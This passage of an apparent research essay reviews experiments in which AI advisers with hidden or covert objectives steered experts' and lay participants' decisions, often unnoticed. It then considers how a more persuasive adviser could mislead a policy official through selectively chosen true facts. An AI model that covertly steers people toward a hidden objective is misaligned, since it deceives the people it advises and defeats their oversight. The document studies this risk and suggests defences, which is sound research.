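*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which professional training did not protect participants from an AI agent's hidden objective. Fifty specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analysed a data set with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again at the final recommendation, there were two defensible options, and a coin toss that participants didn't know about decided which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

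Participants went with the agent's choice on 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's leanings on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

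A preference set by a coin toss is "babbling", meaning it carries no information about which option is better, and an official who knew about the coin would give it no weight. The experts gave it a great deal of weight, but this was not clearly a mistake, because both options were defensible and the arguments were honest. It would be a mistake if the agent's preferences all served the same hidden objective. In that case, someone reviewing the experts' own explanations would rarely learn that an agent had been involved.

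### Why donations didn't move

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no such influence. Participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the winner's decision would be carried out. They first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. They rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The estimates are consistent with AI advice having lowered donations by as much as about £10 or raised them by as much as £1.

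This adviser had no hidden objective, and it hardly pushed users toward its own preference. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Other models push a little more. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five models' donation advice to simulated users followed the models' own preferences without their being instructed to do so.

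The decisions also differed. People deciding how generous to be already know most of what matters, and the amount they planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave afterwards. Someone choosing between unfamiliar fitness trackers has more to learn from an adviser and so is easier to mislead. The official's decision about the drug programme is more like choosing a tracker.

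Maier and colleagues also found, less reassuringly, that the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. An adviser with a hidden objective could agree with the official on everything except the decision it aimed to change.

People can still be manipulated when real money is at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. In one condition, Gemini was told to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another it was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read information cards, which were also slanted. Afterwards, participants could commit money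 in line with their views.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that giving an AI a list of tactics in addition to a hidden objective had no reliable further effect. An official therefore can't count the suspicious phrases in a report to judge how much it might mislead her.

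Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group slanted cards too, so they measured what the conversation added to one-sided information. Sabour and colleagues measured the whole effect of the bias by comparing a biased adviser with a neutral one. The odds ratios from one study and the belief changes in the other therefore estimate different quantities.

### If the adviser were far more persuasive

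Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. There is no comparable reason to expect the official to get better at discounting what she reads. In one of those experiments, the model's persuasive power came mainly from the amount of factual detail in its replies. A superhuman adviser could supply more relevant facts than the official could check, all true and chosen to favour one side.

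In the credulity model, a more persuasive AI would be more likely to have its reports believed by the official. At a small bias this does little harm, because it amounts to letting the AI decide. Above a bias of about 0.33, believing every report is worse for her than ignoring them all. The standard theory predicts babbling at those biases, so she would be protected by ignoring the reports, and a persuasive adviser would remove that protection.

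Persuasion may not keep improving in this way. In the experiment on factual detail, larger models and personalised messages were not the main source of persuasive power, and studies disagree about whether personalisation helps much. If persuasion depends mostly on facts, an adviser may have to inform people to persuade them. But adding tactics to a model's instructions is a weak test of what a much more capable model could do, and an adviser can still lead the official to a false conclusion by selecting which true facts to present.

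She may also be able to protect herself even if she doesn't notice any manipulation. She can decide before reading a report how much she will let it change her mind, as the cautious rules for uncertain alignment require. She can also write down her own judgement first, which made trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading AI advice in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how much an adviser's messages respond to the facts, even when nobody can vary the facts. She could give the model the same trial records twice, posing first as an enthusiast and then as a sceptic, and compare the figures.

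That comparison would expose a model that tailors its advice to what people want to hear, but not one that favours spending regardless of who asks. Writing down her own judgement first also has a drawback, because the more information the model has that she lacks, the worse her first judgement will be and the more she loses by sticking to it.

In all these experiments, people could have detected that the advice was bad or one-sided. Sabour and colleagues' participants could have compared the trackers with the stated budget, and the causal-inference specialists had the training to argue the other side. The official has no such check on a superhuman analysis of her drug programme. Participants often followed the adviser even when they could have questioned it, which gives little reason to expect more resistance from someone who can't, although she might be warier of advice she can't verify.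 Researchers could get closer to her position by having novices take advice on questions that only experts can answer. They would still need an expert to identify the wrong advice, so this method wouldn't work for an adviser that knew more than every expert.
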